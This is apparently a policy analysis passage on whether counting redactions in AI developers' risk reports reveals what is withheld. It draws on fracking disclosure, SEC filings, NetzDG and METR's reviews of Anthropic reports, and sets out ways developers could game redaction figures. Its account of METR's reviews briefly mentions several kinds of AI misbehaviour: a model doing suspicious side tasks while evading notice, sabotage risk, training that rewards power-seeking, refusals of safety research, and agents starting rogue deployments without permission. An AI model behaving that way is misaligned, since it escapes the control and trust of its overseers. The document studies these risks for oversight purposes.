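The number of withheld ingredients fell by 71 per cent while their weight quadrupled, so a company and a campaigner could report opposite trends in secrecy. The number fell partly because companies fracked fewer than half as many wells. The weight rose largely because each job used much more water and because companies increasingly claimed that the sand-like grains that hold the cracks open were proprietary. Even the fall in claims per job is uncertain, since one "proprietary" entry can cover several chemicals.

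In 2016 the registry began encouraging companies to list chemicals separately from the products that contained them, so that rivals couldn't copy a product's recipe. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, examined 108,137 forms to see whether this reduced withholding. In the first full quarter after the change, companies withheld something on 76 per cent of the new forms and 93 per cent of the old type. By the end of 2018 they did so on 88 per cent of the new forms and 85 per cent of the old. If companies had only wanted to protect their recipes, the improvement should have lasted, so they may have had other motives. However, the study counts a form with one secret ingredient the same as a form with dozens, so it could have missed a fall in the number of secrets per form.

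### What happens when a state bans secrecy?

Rates of confidentiality claims differ greatly between states. Underhill and colleagues found at least one claim on 86 per cent of forms in Texas, 73 per cent in Pennsylvania and 47 per cent in Kansas. In California it was 0.4 per cent, or eight forms out of 2,253. California had passed a law barring companies from withholding chemicals' identities as proprietary, and the eight exceptions were either offshore or had begun before 2014. Companies there must give the state the full list of ingredients even if they claim a trade secret, and the state's own form lists chemicals separately from products.

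Colorado also banned trade-secret claims, with much worse results. Its 2022 law requires companies to disclose, through a state website, every chemical they use underground. *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret in Colorado* (Horwitt, 2025), a report for environmental and health groups, found disclosures for only 439 of at least 1,114 wells by May 2025. Of the 31 companies operating these wells, 20 had no disclosures on the site. It wasn't clear who was to blame, because disclosure depends on chemical suppliers, well operators and the state agency. The agency admitted that some companies hadn't complied, but it had published nothing itself until September 2024, nine months late.

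In effect, the ban replaced visible redactions with omissions. The researchers could count the missing disclosures only because operators still had to report the same wells to FracFocus. If a law banned Larkfield from redacting test results, Larkfield's drafters might leave more tests out of the report, and no second registry would show which ones.

### Reporting a claim and having to prove it

The SEC's 2019 change comes closest to separating the effect of marking redactions from the effect of having to justify them. Companies had to mark their redactions for readers both before and after the change, which removed only the requirement to justify them in advance. Redactions then rose, so marking alone was evidently not enough to keep them at their old level.

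Refusals by SEC staff can't explain much of the rise in redacted contracts. Under the old rules, only about 1 per cent of requests failed completely, and a narrowed request still produced a redacted contract. Approving every request would have raised the number of redacted contracts by only about 1 per cent. Nearly all of the extra redactions must therefore be ones that companies wouldn't have requested before.

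Those companies may not have applied before the change because they expected staff to object, which would mean review deterred unjustified secrecy. Or they may have thought a justified redaction wasn't worth the legal fees. The evidence can't distinguish between these explanations because the SEC removed the risk of refusal and the cost of applying on the same day. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon found that insiders traded more heavily around redacted contracts after the change, which suggests that some of the new redactions hid important information. But prices reflected information no more slowly than before.

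The other two cases are less helpful. Companies can make most confidentiality claims on FracFocus without proof, and claims there remain very common. California is the striking exception, but it banned claims instead of asking companies to prove them. The EPA did start asking for proof, but its figures don't cover the period before the new rules. To measure the effect of requiring proof, a state could require AI developers to publish counts of their redactions for a year or two before anyone reviews the redactions, and then see how far the counts fall once reviews begin.

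## What have outside reviews of AI developers' redactions found?

Since 2025, METR has read unpublished versions of several Anthropic safety documents and reported on what the company left out. In its first two reviews, METR found the redactions justified on the whole. In its latest reviews, the withheld evidence affected its conclusions much more. A table of how many redactions were made and why would not have reliably shown readers this difference.

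### The 2025 pilot

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company considered the risk very low, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports that conclusion.

METR received the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, so it could compare them. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted review by an internal team, and employees answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the assessment depended on. It published the list but could not publish the answers.

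METR called Anthropic's redactions relatively small and didn't count them. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had got. Anthropic's reasons were that the information could help people misuse the models or was commercially sensitive, and METR agreed. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, which METR thought valuable because it gives readers some assurance that the redactions don't affect the rest of the text.

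Anthropic had redacted some information that mattered, including an estimate of the increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) behind Opus 4. It had also removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed to judge whether the report's argument applied to the newer model. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The final version states that METR received this information but does not describe what it showed.

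METR still considered these redactions appropriate. They were material because they prevented readers from checking a step in the argument, but they were also legitimate because disclosure would plausibly have helped competitors. A regulator who treated every material redaction as abusive would have wrongly accused Anthropic.

### Five redactions in March 2026

METR found that two of the five redactions in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report had imprecise labels. Anthropic had labelled the commercially sensitive passage as intellectual property, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label on the only public-safety redaction.

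METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

The same five redactions can produce three different overturn rates, depending on what counts as overturned. If only wholly unjustified redactions count, the rate is zero. If redactions that removed slightly too much also count, as partial denials do in the EPA's statistics on chemical secrets, the rate is 20 per cent. Counting imprecise labels instead gives 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure would be unfair to Anthropic as a measure of unjustified secrecy, because a passage can have the wrong label and still deserve protection. But a count of redactions by ground depends on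 the labels, so two doubtful labels out of five would make it rather unreliable.

The finding of no unjustified redactions is also weak evidence. Even if 39 per cent of Anthropic's redactions were unjustified, matching the EPA's denial rate, a random sample of five would contain no unjustified ones about 8 per cent of the time (0.61^5 ≈ 0.08).

METR learned more from what Anthropic told it privately than from the five passages. It asked more than two dozen questions, and several of the answers changed its criticisms:

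- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs that they rewarded the model for seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. This and other details persuaded METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one.
- In one experiment, the model tried to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic said that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect that other experiments had undetected problems.
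- Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR had objected that Anthropic hadn't analysed why, and dropped the objection after the company explained the cause.

The report omitted all of this information without marking the omissions as redactions. A reader who knew only that there were five redactions, none of them important, would have had a reassuring but incomplete picture. The public knows about these exchanges only because METR disclosed them in its review.

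### A section without redactions

METR's next review shows that information can be missing even when nothing is redacted. In May 2026, METR examined a section of Anthropic's February risk report about whether AI could automate research and development in any field, with catastrophic results. The section had no specific redactions, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared a non-public supplement containing some of the evidence behind its claims. The supplement included an internal review of the report, some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the list of questions from a staff survey about using the model.

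The survey questions would have been useful to the public. METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of how Anthropic had framed the questions and how few answer choices it offered. Someone who hadn't seen the questions would struggle to make that criticism. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative one, a small mistake that an auditor checking only redactions would not have looked for.

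METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. Based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed in the end because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The supplement therefore doesn't seem to have hidden anything decisive. The main problem was the weakness of the published argument, which a count of what Anthropic withheld would not have revealed.

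### The redaction summary statement

In May 2026 METR also published its first assessment of several companies together, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR much non-public information and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

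The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which METR says whether anything important to its conclusions is missing. Here METR stated that no company had redacted such information, except where the report explicitly noted it. METR calls a statement with reservations "qualified", the word financial auditors use when they can't fully approve a company's accounts.

The four companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. However, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself before it was made public. A company could also leave the project without an announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information.

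METR describes the limits of this arrangement. It mentioned redactions only if it subjectively judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not qualify its statement in response. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its core assessment.

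Readers of a redaction summary statement can therefore learn whether the redactions were material, which a count can't show, but not whether a company removed three details or three hundred. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, whereas aggregate reporting depends partly on comparing developers. And the statement would have been the same if a fifth company had joined the project and left when it saw its private report. METR could make such a withdrawal visible by publishing how many companies started and how many finished.

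### The August 2026 risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report separately. The first review covered misalignment, the possibility that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the report's internal version. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

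The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

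The review contained no redactions, but the public version of the report it reviewed lacked examples that had changed the reviewers' minds. A count of redactions could refer to either document. Someone who read only "no redactions were made to our review" might wrongly conclude that the public had seen everything relevant.

The second review, published on 5 November, covered automated research. Using the private report and other internal data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

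This disagreement was about a small difference in wording, which mattered because the threshold includes doubling the pace of AI progress. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

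The sentence expressing Anthropic's doubt would have added at most one to a count of redactions, but it may have been the most important sentence in the section for a reader who wanted to know whether the company had reached its own threshold. The sentence alone probably would not have helped a competitor, although the figures around it might have.

Redactions in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would also be awkward to count because its contents pages refer to one of the models only as "Model 2". A placeholder name withholds information without leaving a gap in the text, so a counting rule would have to specify whether it is a redaction.

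### Redacting most of the best evidence

METR published its most extensive assessment on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The staff saw internal figures on training, computing power and test scores, and forecasts for a future model.

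METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and did so extensively. In the assessment's redaction summary, METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had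 agreed to protect. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Much of the evidence that remained came from one index of benchmark scores, which suggested that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic with only the public evidence could therefore argue for a much smaller acceleration than METR's central estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the public argument is just the part METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

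Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A reader who expects a shortage of computing power to slow it soon can't check how METR ruled this out. Publishing the missing evidence might not resolve the question, because METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

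The evidence seems to have changed the METR team's view. Mowshowitz says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the published index and how much from the material Anthropic removed.

### Anthropic's case and Parliament's request

Anthropic has a reasonable case for the redactions. Competitors would want figures on how it divides its computing power, or forecasts for an unreleased model. If METR is right that AI progress is speeding up dangerously, helping other developers go faster would make the problem worse. Anthropic also let METR publish an alarming conclusion and say publicly that most of the best evidence was missing. A company that mainly wanted to look good would probably have redacted differently, or not invited METR in. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if they were necessary to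 get the report.

Because Anthropic's reason serves both the company's commercial interests and public safety, a reader can't tell which of the two justified a particular redaction, or whether either did.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's complete assessment or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic refused on 4 December. White, who heads Anthropic's UK office, gave one reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work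 hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) recognised the case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December.

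Byrne's distinction is sound, since a committee that keeps the text confidential doesn't speed up anyone's AI development. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and attackers do target even specialist evaluators. METR's *Updates* page reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But this risk supports strict conditions, such as reading the text in a secure room, more than it supports a complete refusal.

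### Would counts and grounds have revealed the decisive gaps?

The table shows the numbers and reasons a reader could have learned from these reviews, next to what METR concluded after seeing the withheld material.

| METR's review | Redactions | Grounds | Importance of the withheld information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | "Relatively small", no count | Misuse, commercial sensitivity | Some material, though METR thought the redactions appropriate |
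| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 5 | Intellectual property 4, public safety 1 | Redactions had little influence; private answers changed several criticisms |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | 0 | None | Apparently not decisive, despite a private supplement |
| Four companies, May 2026 | No count | No breakdown | Nothing important missing except where noted |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | 0 in the review itself | None | Withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring |
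| Automated research section, November 2026 | No count | No breakdown | Private figures suggested that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | No count | Could accelerate other developers | A majority of the most informative evidence missing |

In these reviews, the number of redactions was a poor guide to what was missing. The five redactions in March hid almost nothing that mattered to METR. The October review had no redactions of its own, but the report it examined lacked important examples. The most telling information in the August report was a single sentence. The earlier calculation of how strongly a high count indicates abuse assumed that abuse raises the count.

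The reasons given for redactions aren't a much better guide to their importance. Anthropic gave commercial reasons for removing material information from the pilot, unimportant passages from the Opus 4.6 report and most of the best evidence from the acceleration assessment. A table that sorted redactions by reason would have put all three in much the same category.

A count of missing passages would probably have been most useful for the acceleration assessment, where a large number might have led journalists to ask what was missing. Even there, readers learned more from METR's one sentence about a majority of the most informative evidence than they could have from a count.

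That sentence is a rough form of aggregate reporting. METR measured the redactions against the evidence that mattered most to its conclusions, which is a better denominator than all the text. Suppose a reviewer of Larkfield's risk report identified the ten most important pieces of evidence, and Larkfield had withheld six of them, including the monitoring failures on page 47. The reviewer could publish "six of ten" without revealing any of them, whereas a count of paragraphs would show only 5 per cent withheld. The reviewer has to decide what counts as one piece of evidence, and two experts might choose different lists. But because the developer doesn't choose the list, it can't skew this figure as easily as a count of paragraphs.

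Trends in either measure would need careful interpretation. The redactions were relatively small in 2025 and covered most of the best evidence in November 2026, but METR's access also grew. An evaluator that sees more secrets can include more of them in its draft, which gives the developer more to remove. The public learned far more about Anthropic's research from the heavily redacted assessment than it would have from a short, unredacted review.

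### Mostly one reviewer and one developer

Seven reviews are too few to establish how often developers abuse redactions. They are also not independent, because two concern the same August report and nearly all involve the same two organisations. METR's publications list includes reviews of risk reports from only one company, Anthropic.

There is little comparable information about other developers. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, but gave one redaction statement for all participants. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 adds a little evidence about OpenAI. Sato, commenting online for METR, listed three kinds of redacted material: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. None of this affected METR's conclusions. The result for Opus 4.6 was similar, but the GPT-5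 redactions were in an evaluator's report on one model, so they can't show whether OpenAI redacts its own safety documents more or less fairly than Anthropic does.

The lack of data also distorts comparisons between developers. Anthropic is the company known to have withheld most of the best evidence because it let an evaluator see that evidence and report that it was missing. A developer that doesn't let reviewers in never receives such a finding. If customers or regulators punished Anthropic for the evaluator's statement, other companies would learn to keep evaluators out.

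Relying on METR has its own risks, because it needs companies to keep giving it access and says that this influenced how it handled redactions in the four-company project. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, so it is clearly not approving whatever it receives. Having a second reviewer read the same passages would show how much depends on one organisation's judgement. Such a comparison may become possible, as Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

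More reviewers would not help much if each had to invent its own standard. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. Without such claims, reviewers also have no agreed list of the evidence a report should contain, and they would need one to count the omissions a developer didn't mark.

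## How could an AI developer game the figures?

A developer can improve its redaction figures without telling readers anything more, by changing how it writes its reports, where it keeps the evidence or what it counts. Reporting rules can block most of these tactics, though every rule has drawbacks. The simplest tactic, and the hardest to stop, is to leave information out of the report instead of redacting it.

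### What English hospitals did with their targets

From 2001 the British government published yearly star ratings for health service organisations in England, based on about 50 targets. Bad ratings exposed managers to public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how managers responded.

Some health services changed their records to meet targets. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to fit. Others kept accurate records but met targets in ways that defeated their purpose. Hospitals had four hours to deal with each emergency patient, so some made patients queue outside in ambulances until staff could see them within that limit. One hospital met its target for new eye patients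 by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

The targets still achieved a lot. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that the approach worked and wrote that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". In 2004/05 hospitals reported dealing with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time. Published redaction counts could have a similarly mixed effect, with developers making fewer careless redactions while those with the most to hide learn to keep what they withhold out of the count.

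Bevan and Hood argue that gaming tends to spread because honest managers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A developer that truthfully reports 40 redactions might conclude the same when a rival reports none.

AI developers could pick up two habits of Soviet factory managers. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible manager exceeded the target only slightly. Similarly, a developer that expects comparison with its own past figures has a reason to keep some unnecessary redactions that it can remove later to show improvement. Thresholds cause a different problem, because performance clusters around them. If a regulator audited every report with more than 5 per cent of its text missing, many reports would probably come in just below 5 per cent.

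### One report, counted four ways

Larkfield's 100-page risk report shows how much the figures can change while the withheld information stays the same. No two of its 40 withheld paragraphs are adjacent, so each is a separate passage. The table gives four counts for the original report and each of three redrafts.

| Version | Passages withheld | Words withheld | Pages affected | Documents affected |
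|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 1,200 of 40,000 (3%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 1 of 1 |
| Merged | 1 | 1,200 of 40,000 (3%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 1 of 1 |
| Merged and padded | 1 | 1,200 of 80,000 (1.5%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 1 of 1 |
| Rewritten | 0 | 0 of 37,800 | 0 of 95 | 0 of 1 |

In the merged version, Larkfield's staff move all the sensitive paragraphs into a three-page appendix and black it out. The number of passages falls from 40 to one, and readers can no longer see that something is missing from the chapter on monitoring. A rule that redactions must stay where the text originally stood would prevent this. Counting words instead of passages would also keep the figure from falling, since merging doesn't change the number of words. But word counts give less weight to a three-word test result than to a long description of office security, and they need a special rule for charts and tables.

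A developer might also split redactions. If an auditor finds that only the paragraph on page 47 was unjustified, Larkfield's overturn rate is one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. If Larkfield had recorded each of the other 39 paragraphs as five separate sentences, the rate would be one in 196, or about 0.5 per cent. To prevent this, the rules could define a passage as an unbroken stretch of text withheld on the same ground. But this definition makes merging easier, so a regulator would also need the word count.

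A developer can lower its rate by padding the document, which increases the denominator. If Larkfield adds 100 pages on the history of AI and the company's values, its rate by words falls by half. The regulator could require the raw number beside every rate, or calculate the rate only from the chapters that the law requires. Under the second option, somebody has to decide which chapters count, and the developer no longer gets any credit for useful background material outside them.

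In the last version, the staff delete the 40 paragraphs before the report is final, so every count is zero. They also cut about 1,000 words elsewhere that referred to the missing text and would now make readers curious. According to page 47, the model "generally operated within its monitoring arrangements". But readers of the original report had 1,000 more words of evidence, knew where the gaps were and could ask why a monitoring result was a trade secret.

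The best rule against this would require Larkfield to compare the published report with the version its managers used when they decided to release the model, and to count everything that had been cut. But ordinary edits would then count as withheld information unless someone separated the cuts for style from the cuts for confidentiality. Staff might also write less candid internal reports if they knew that an auditor would compare the versions.

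Each trick affects the four counts differently, so a developer that had to publish all four would find it harder to improve its figures unnoticed. Merging would cause a sudden fall in the number of passages with no change in the number of words. Another defence, suggested by Bevan and Hood, is to make the assessment less predictable. For example, after developers had submitted their reports, a regulator could pick at random which count to use when choosing whom to audit. Developers would probably complain that they could not know the standard in advance.

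### Facebook's 886 complaints

Facebook's first report under Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) shows how a company can lower a legally required total by choosing what to count. The act required large social networks to publish figures every six months on complaints about illegal content, such as hate speech. Facebook reported 886 complaints for the first half of 2018, while Twitter reported 264,818.

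The table takes its figures from the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, Bundesregierung's *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021).

| Half-year | Facebook (complaints) | Twitter (complaints) | YouTube (items of content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2018 | 886 | 264,818 | 214,827 |
| Second half of 2018 | 500 | 256,462 | 250,957 |
| First half of 2019 | 674 | 496,346 | 304,425 |
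| Second half of 2019 | 3,087 | 843,527 | 277,478 |
| First half of 2020 | 4,292 | 765,715 | 388,824 |
| Second half of 2020 | 4,211 | 811,469 | 323,792 |

The companies' use of different units can't explain such a gap. Facebook's 886 complaints concerned 1,704 items, still less than 1 per cent of YouTube's number.

Facebook users could report a post for breaking the company's own rules or fill in a special NetzDG form, but Facebook counted only complaints made through the form. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Friehe, 2020), a statement to parliament, the president of the Federal Office of Justice calls the form relatively hidden and hard to use. Many of the complaints that Facebook left out probably also concerned illegal posts, since its *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018) says that the company's own rules "in many instances" track German law.

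Anyone who compared the companies' reports could see that Facebook's total was odd. According to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law, observers blamed the low figure for the second half of 2018 on the company's complicated complaints procedure. The Federal Office of Justice checked every report the networks published and tested their complaint procedures on different phones and computers. It concluded that Facebook's report covered only a small part of the complaints it had received. The office also objected to what the report said about the organisation and training of staff, and about how Facebook informed users of its decisions.

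In July 2019 the office fined Facebook €2 million, out of a possible €50 million. It was the first fine against a social network under the act, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2019). Facebook objected, and the fine was still not final in June 2020, nearly two years after the company published the report.

Facebook's total rose more than sixfold between the first half of 2019 and the first half of 2020. Friehe says the office's proceedings led some networks to greatly improve their complaint procedures, which may explain part of the increase. But Facebook's total for the second half of 2020 was still less than 1 per cent of Twitter's. The fine may therefore have changed Facebook's behaviour without making its figures comparable with its rivals'.

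An AI developer could copy the method by counting only the redactions that pass through a formal procedure. If Larkfield's legal department removed 12 paragraphs and its engineers had already removed the other 28, the company could report 12 redactions. The rules should therefore define a redaction as any text left out of the published version for confidentiality, whoever removed it. Larkfield would then have to track cuts in every department. The German case also suggests that outsiders will notice an implausible total more easily if several developers have to publish comparable totals.

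### Respectable reasons and trivial redactions

A developer can also change the reasons it gives for withholding text. Larkfield originally attributed 24 redactions to trade secrets and six to public safety. If it adds public safety as a second ground for all 24 trade-secret redactions, it can announce that 30 of its 40 redactions, or 75 per cent, protect the public. A second ground can also keep a redaction in place if a reviewer rejects the first.

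One solution is to require the developer to name a main ground, the one without which it would have published the text. But some redactions have two independent justifications. A more accurate rule would put each combination in its own row, such as "trade secret and public safety: 24". With four grounds there are 15 possible combinations, so the table would be harder to read, and very small numbers might reveal something about the redacted text.

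The order in which a company considers its grounds also affects its figures. According to the German government, networks sometimes checked a complaint against their own rules first, and considered German law only if the post didn't break those rules. YouTube attributed 27.7 per cent of its removals to NetzDG in the first half of 2018 but only 2.5 per cent in the second half of 2020, although it removed more content in the later period. Readers can't tell from these percentages whether users complained about different things or YouTube changed its rules or procedures. AI developers could avoid this ambiguity by publishing the order in which they apply their grounds and announcing any change.

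A developer that fears a spot check more than a high total can benefit from redacting trivia. Larkfield could black out 160 harmless details, such as employees' names and software version numbers, and raise its total from 40 to 200. If an auditor reads 20 redactions chosen at random, the chance that page 47 is among them falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Journalists will also find that most of the redactions they ask about have a boring explanation.

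A regulator could require a separate total for routine redactions, such as names and telephone numbers, and have auditors focus on the rest. It could also ask developers how many redactions are material. The developer would make that judgement first, so Larkfield might classify page 47 as routine. But an employee would then have to record a specific false statement, which an auditor could later check. Only the totals should be public, since marking individual passages as important would show competitors and attackers where to look.

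### Evidence kept elsewhere

Larkfield could cut its redaction count from 40 to 16 by moving its 24 trade-secret paragraphs into a confidential annex and publishing the report without them. If an employee instead described the monitoring failures to a regulator by telephone, there would be no annex to count. Anthropic's section had no redactions but came with a private supplement, so a count can miss such material even when nobody is trying to game it.

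The remedy is to treat any document the report relies on as part of the report, and to publish the number of private briefings with their dates and general subjects. But a developer that answers a reviewer's questions in detail would then have a higher total than one that refuses, and might decide to share less. The table should therefore have a separate line for material that outside reviewers have seen, so that readers don't mistake cooperation for secrecy.

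A developer may also narrow what the report covers. If 30 of Larkfield's 40 redactions concern a model it uses only internally, it can cut the total to 10 by leaving that model out. It can also end the reporting period the day before a test goes badly and start the next one a month later. English hospitals did something similar when they brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their waiting times. American agencies can remove a FOIA request from their release rate by closing it as withdrawn.

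To stop developers from leaving periods or models out of their figures, the rules would need to require reporting periods without gaps and a list of every model above a fixed size, including unreleased ones. Competitors could use such a list to learn how many models a developer is training. Publishing only the number of models, six months late, would reduce that risk, but readers would have to wait longer to see that a model was missing.

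Rules about which companies must report can be hard to enforce, as German officials discovered. Germany required networks with at least two million registered users there to publish complaint figures, but Friehe says that companies published numbers of "active" or "logged-in" users rather than registered ones, often without a figure for Germany. Officials had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

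The office also had trouble identifying the right company. heise online's *Wrong recipient* reports that a court in Bonn overturned fines of €5.125 million against the messaging service Telegram because the office had addressed them to a company that did not control the service. The office could still appeal. These fines concerned other duties under the same act, but an AI developer with several subsidiaries could cause similar confusion. The reporting duty should fall on whichever company controls the model, and regulators should be able to demand the information needed to identify it.

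### Changing the definitions

Suppose Larkfield counts redacted paragraphs in its first year and reports 40. The next year it counts decisions to redact instead. The same 40 paragraphs came from 12 decisions, so Larkfield announces that redactions have fallen by 70 per cent.

Some changes in definition are harder to spot. English ambulance services classified emergencies so differently that the share of calls in the most urgent category ranged from below 10 per cent to above 50 per cent. A service could have improved its reported response times by reclassifying difficult calls as less urgent. In Germany, TikTok reported 1,050 complaints for the second half of 2019 and 141,830 for the next six months. The totals alone don't show whether more users complained, complaining became easier or TikTok began to count differently.

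An outside body should therefore write the definitions, and whenever one changes, developers should report a year of figures under both the old and new versions. This would roughly double the counting work for that year and make officials reluctant to correct a bad definition, but that may be better than letting each company correct it in its own favour.

Even fixed definitions don't help if nobody recognises that an event should be counted, as happened with the FBI's uncounted searches. Many wrong figures may be honest mistakes. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 English hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19, but found evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three.

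### Does counting redactions reward vagueness?

The most serious objection to aggregate reporting is that it rewards developers for writing less. A developer that describes a dangerous experiment in detail and then redacts the dangerous part will report more redactions than one that writes "we conducted appropriate tests". The second developer looks more open even though its report tells readers less. If journalists and regulators treat redactions as a sign of secrecy, developers will learn to write vague reports with nothing to redact.

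The incentive can be strong. A self-interested developer will omit information instead of redacting it when

q × F < n × r

Here q is the chance that someone discovers the omission, F is what the developer then loses, n is the number of redactions it would otherwise report and r is the reputational cost of each. Suppose each reported redaction costs Larkfield $25,000 in lost trust, so 40 cost it $1 million. If someone discovered that it had left the same paragraphs out, it would lose $21 million, as in the earlier example. With a 2 per cent chance of discovery, omission costs $420,000 on average, so Larkfield omits the paragraphs. It would redact them only if the chance of discovery were above about 4.8 per cent.

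This applies even if all 40 redactions are justified, so a bare count would penalise honest developers for being precise. The English eye patients show what can happen when organisations improve the measured part of their work at the expense of the rest. Adding more measures is not enough. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion if important work remains unmeasured.

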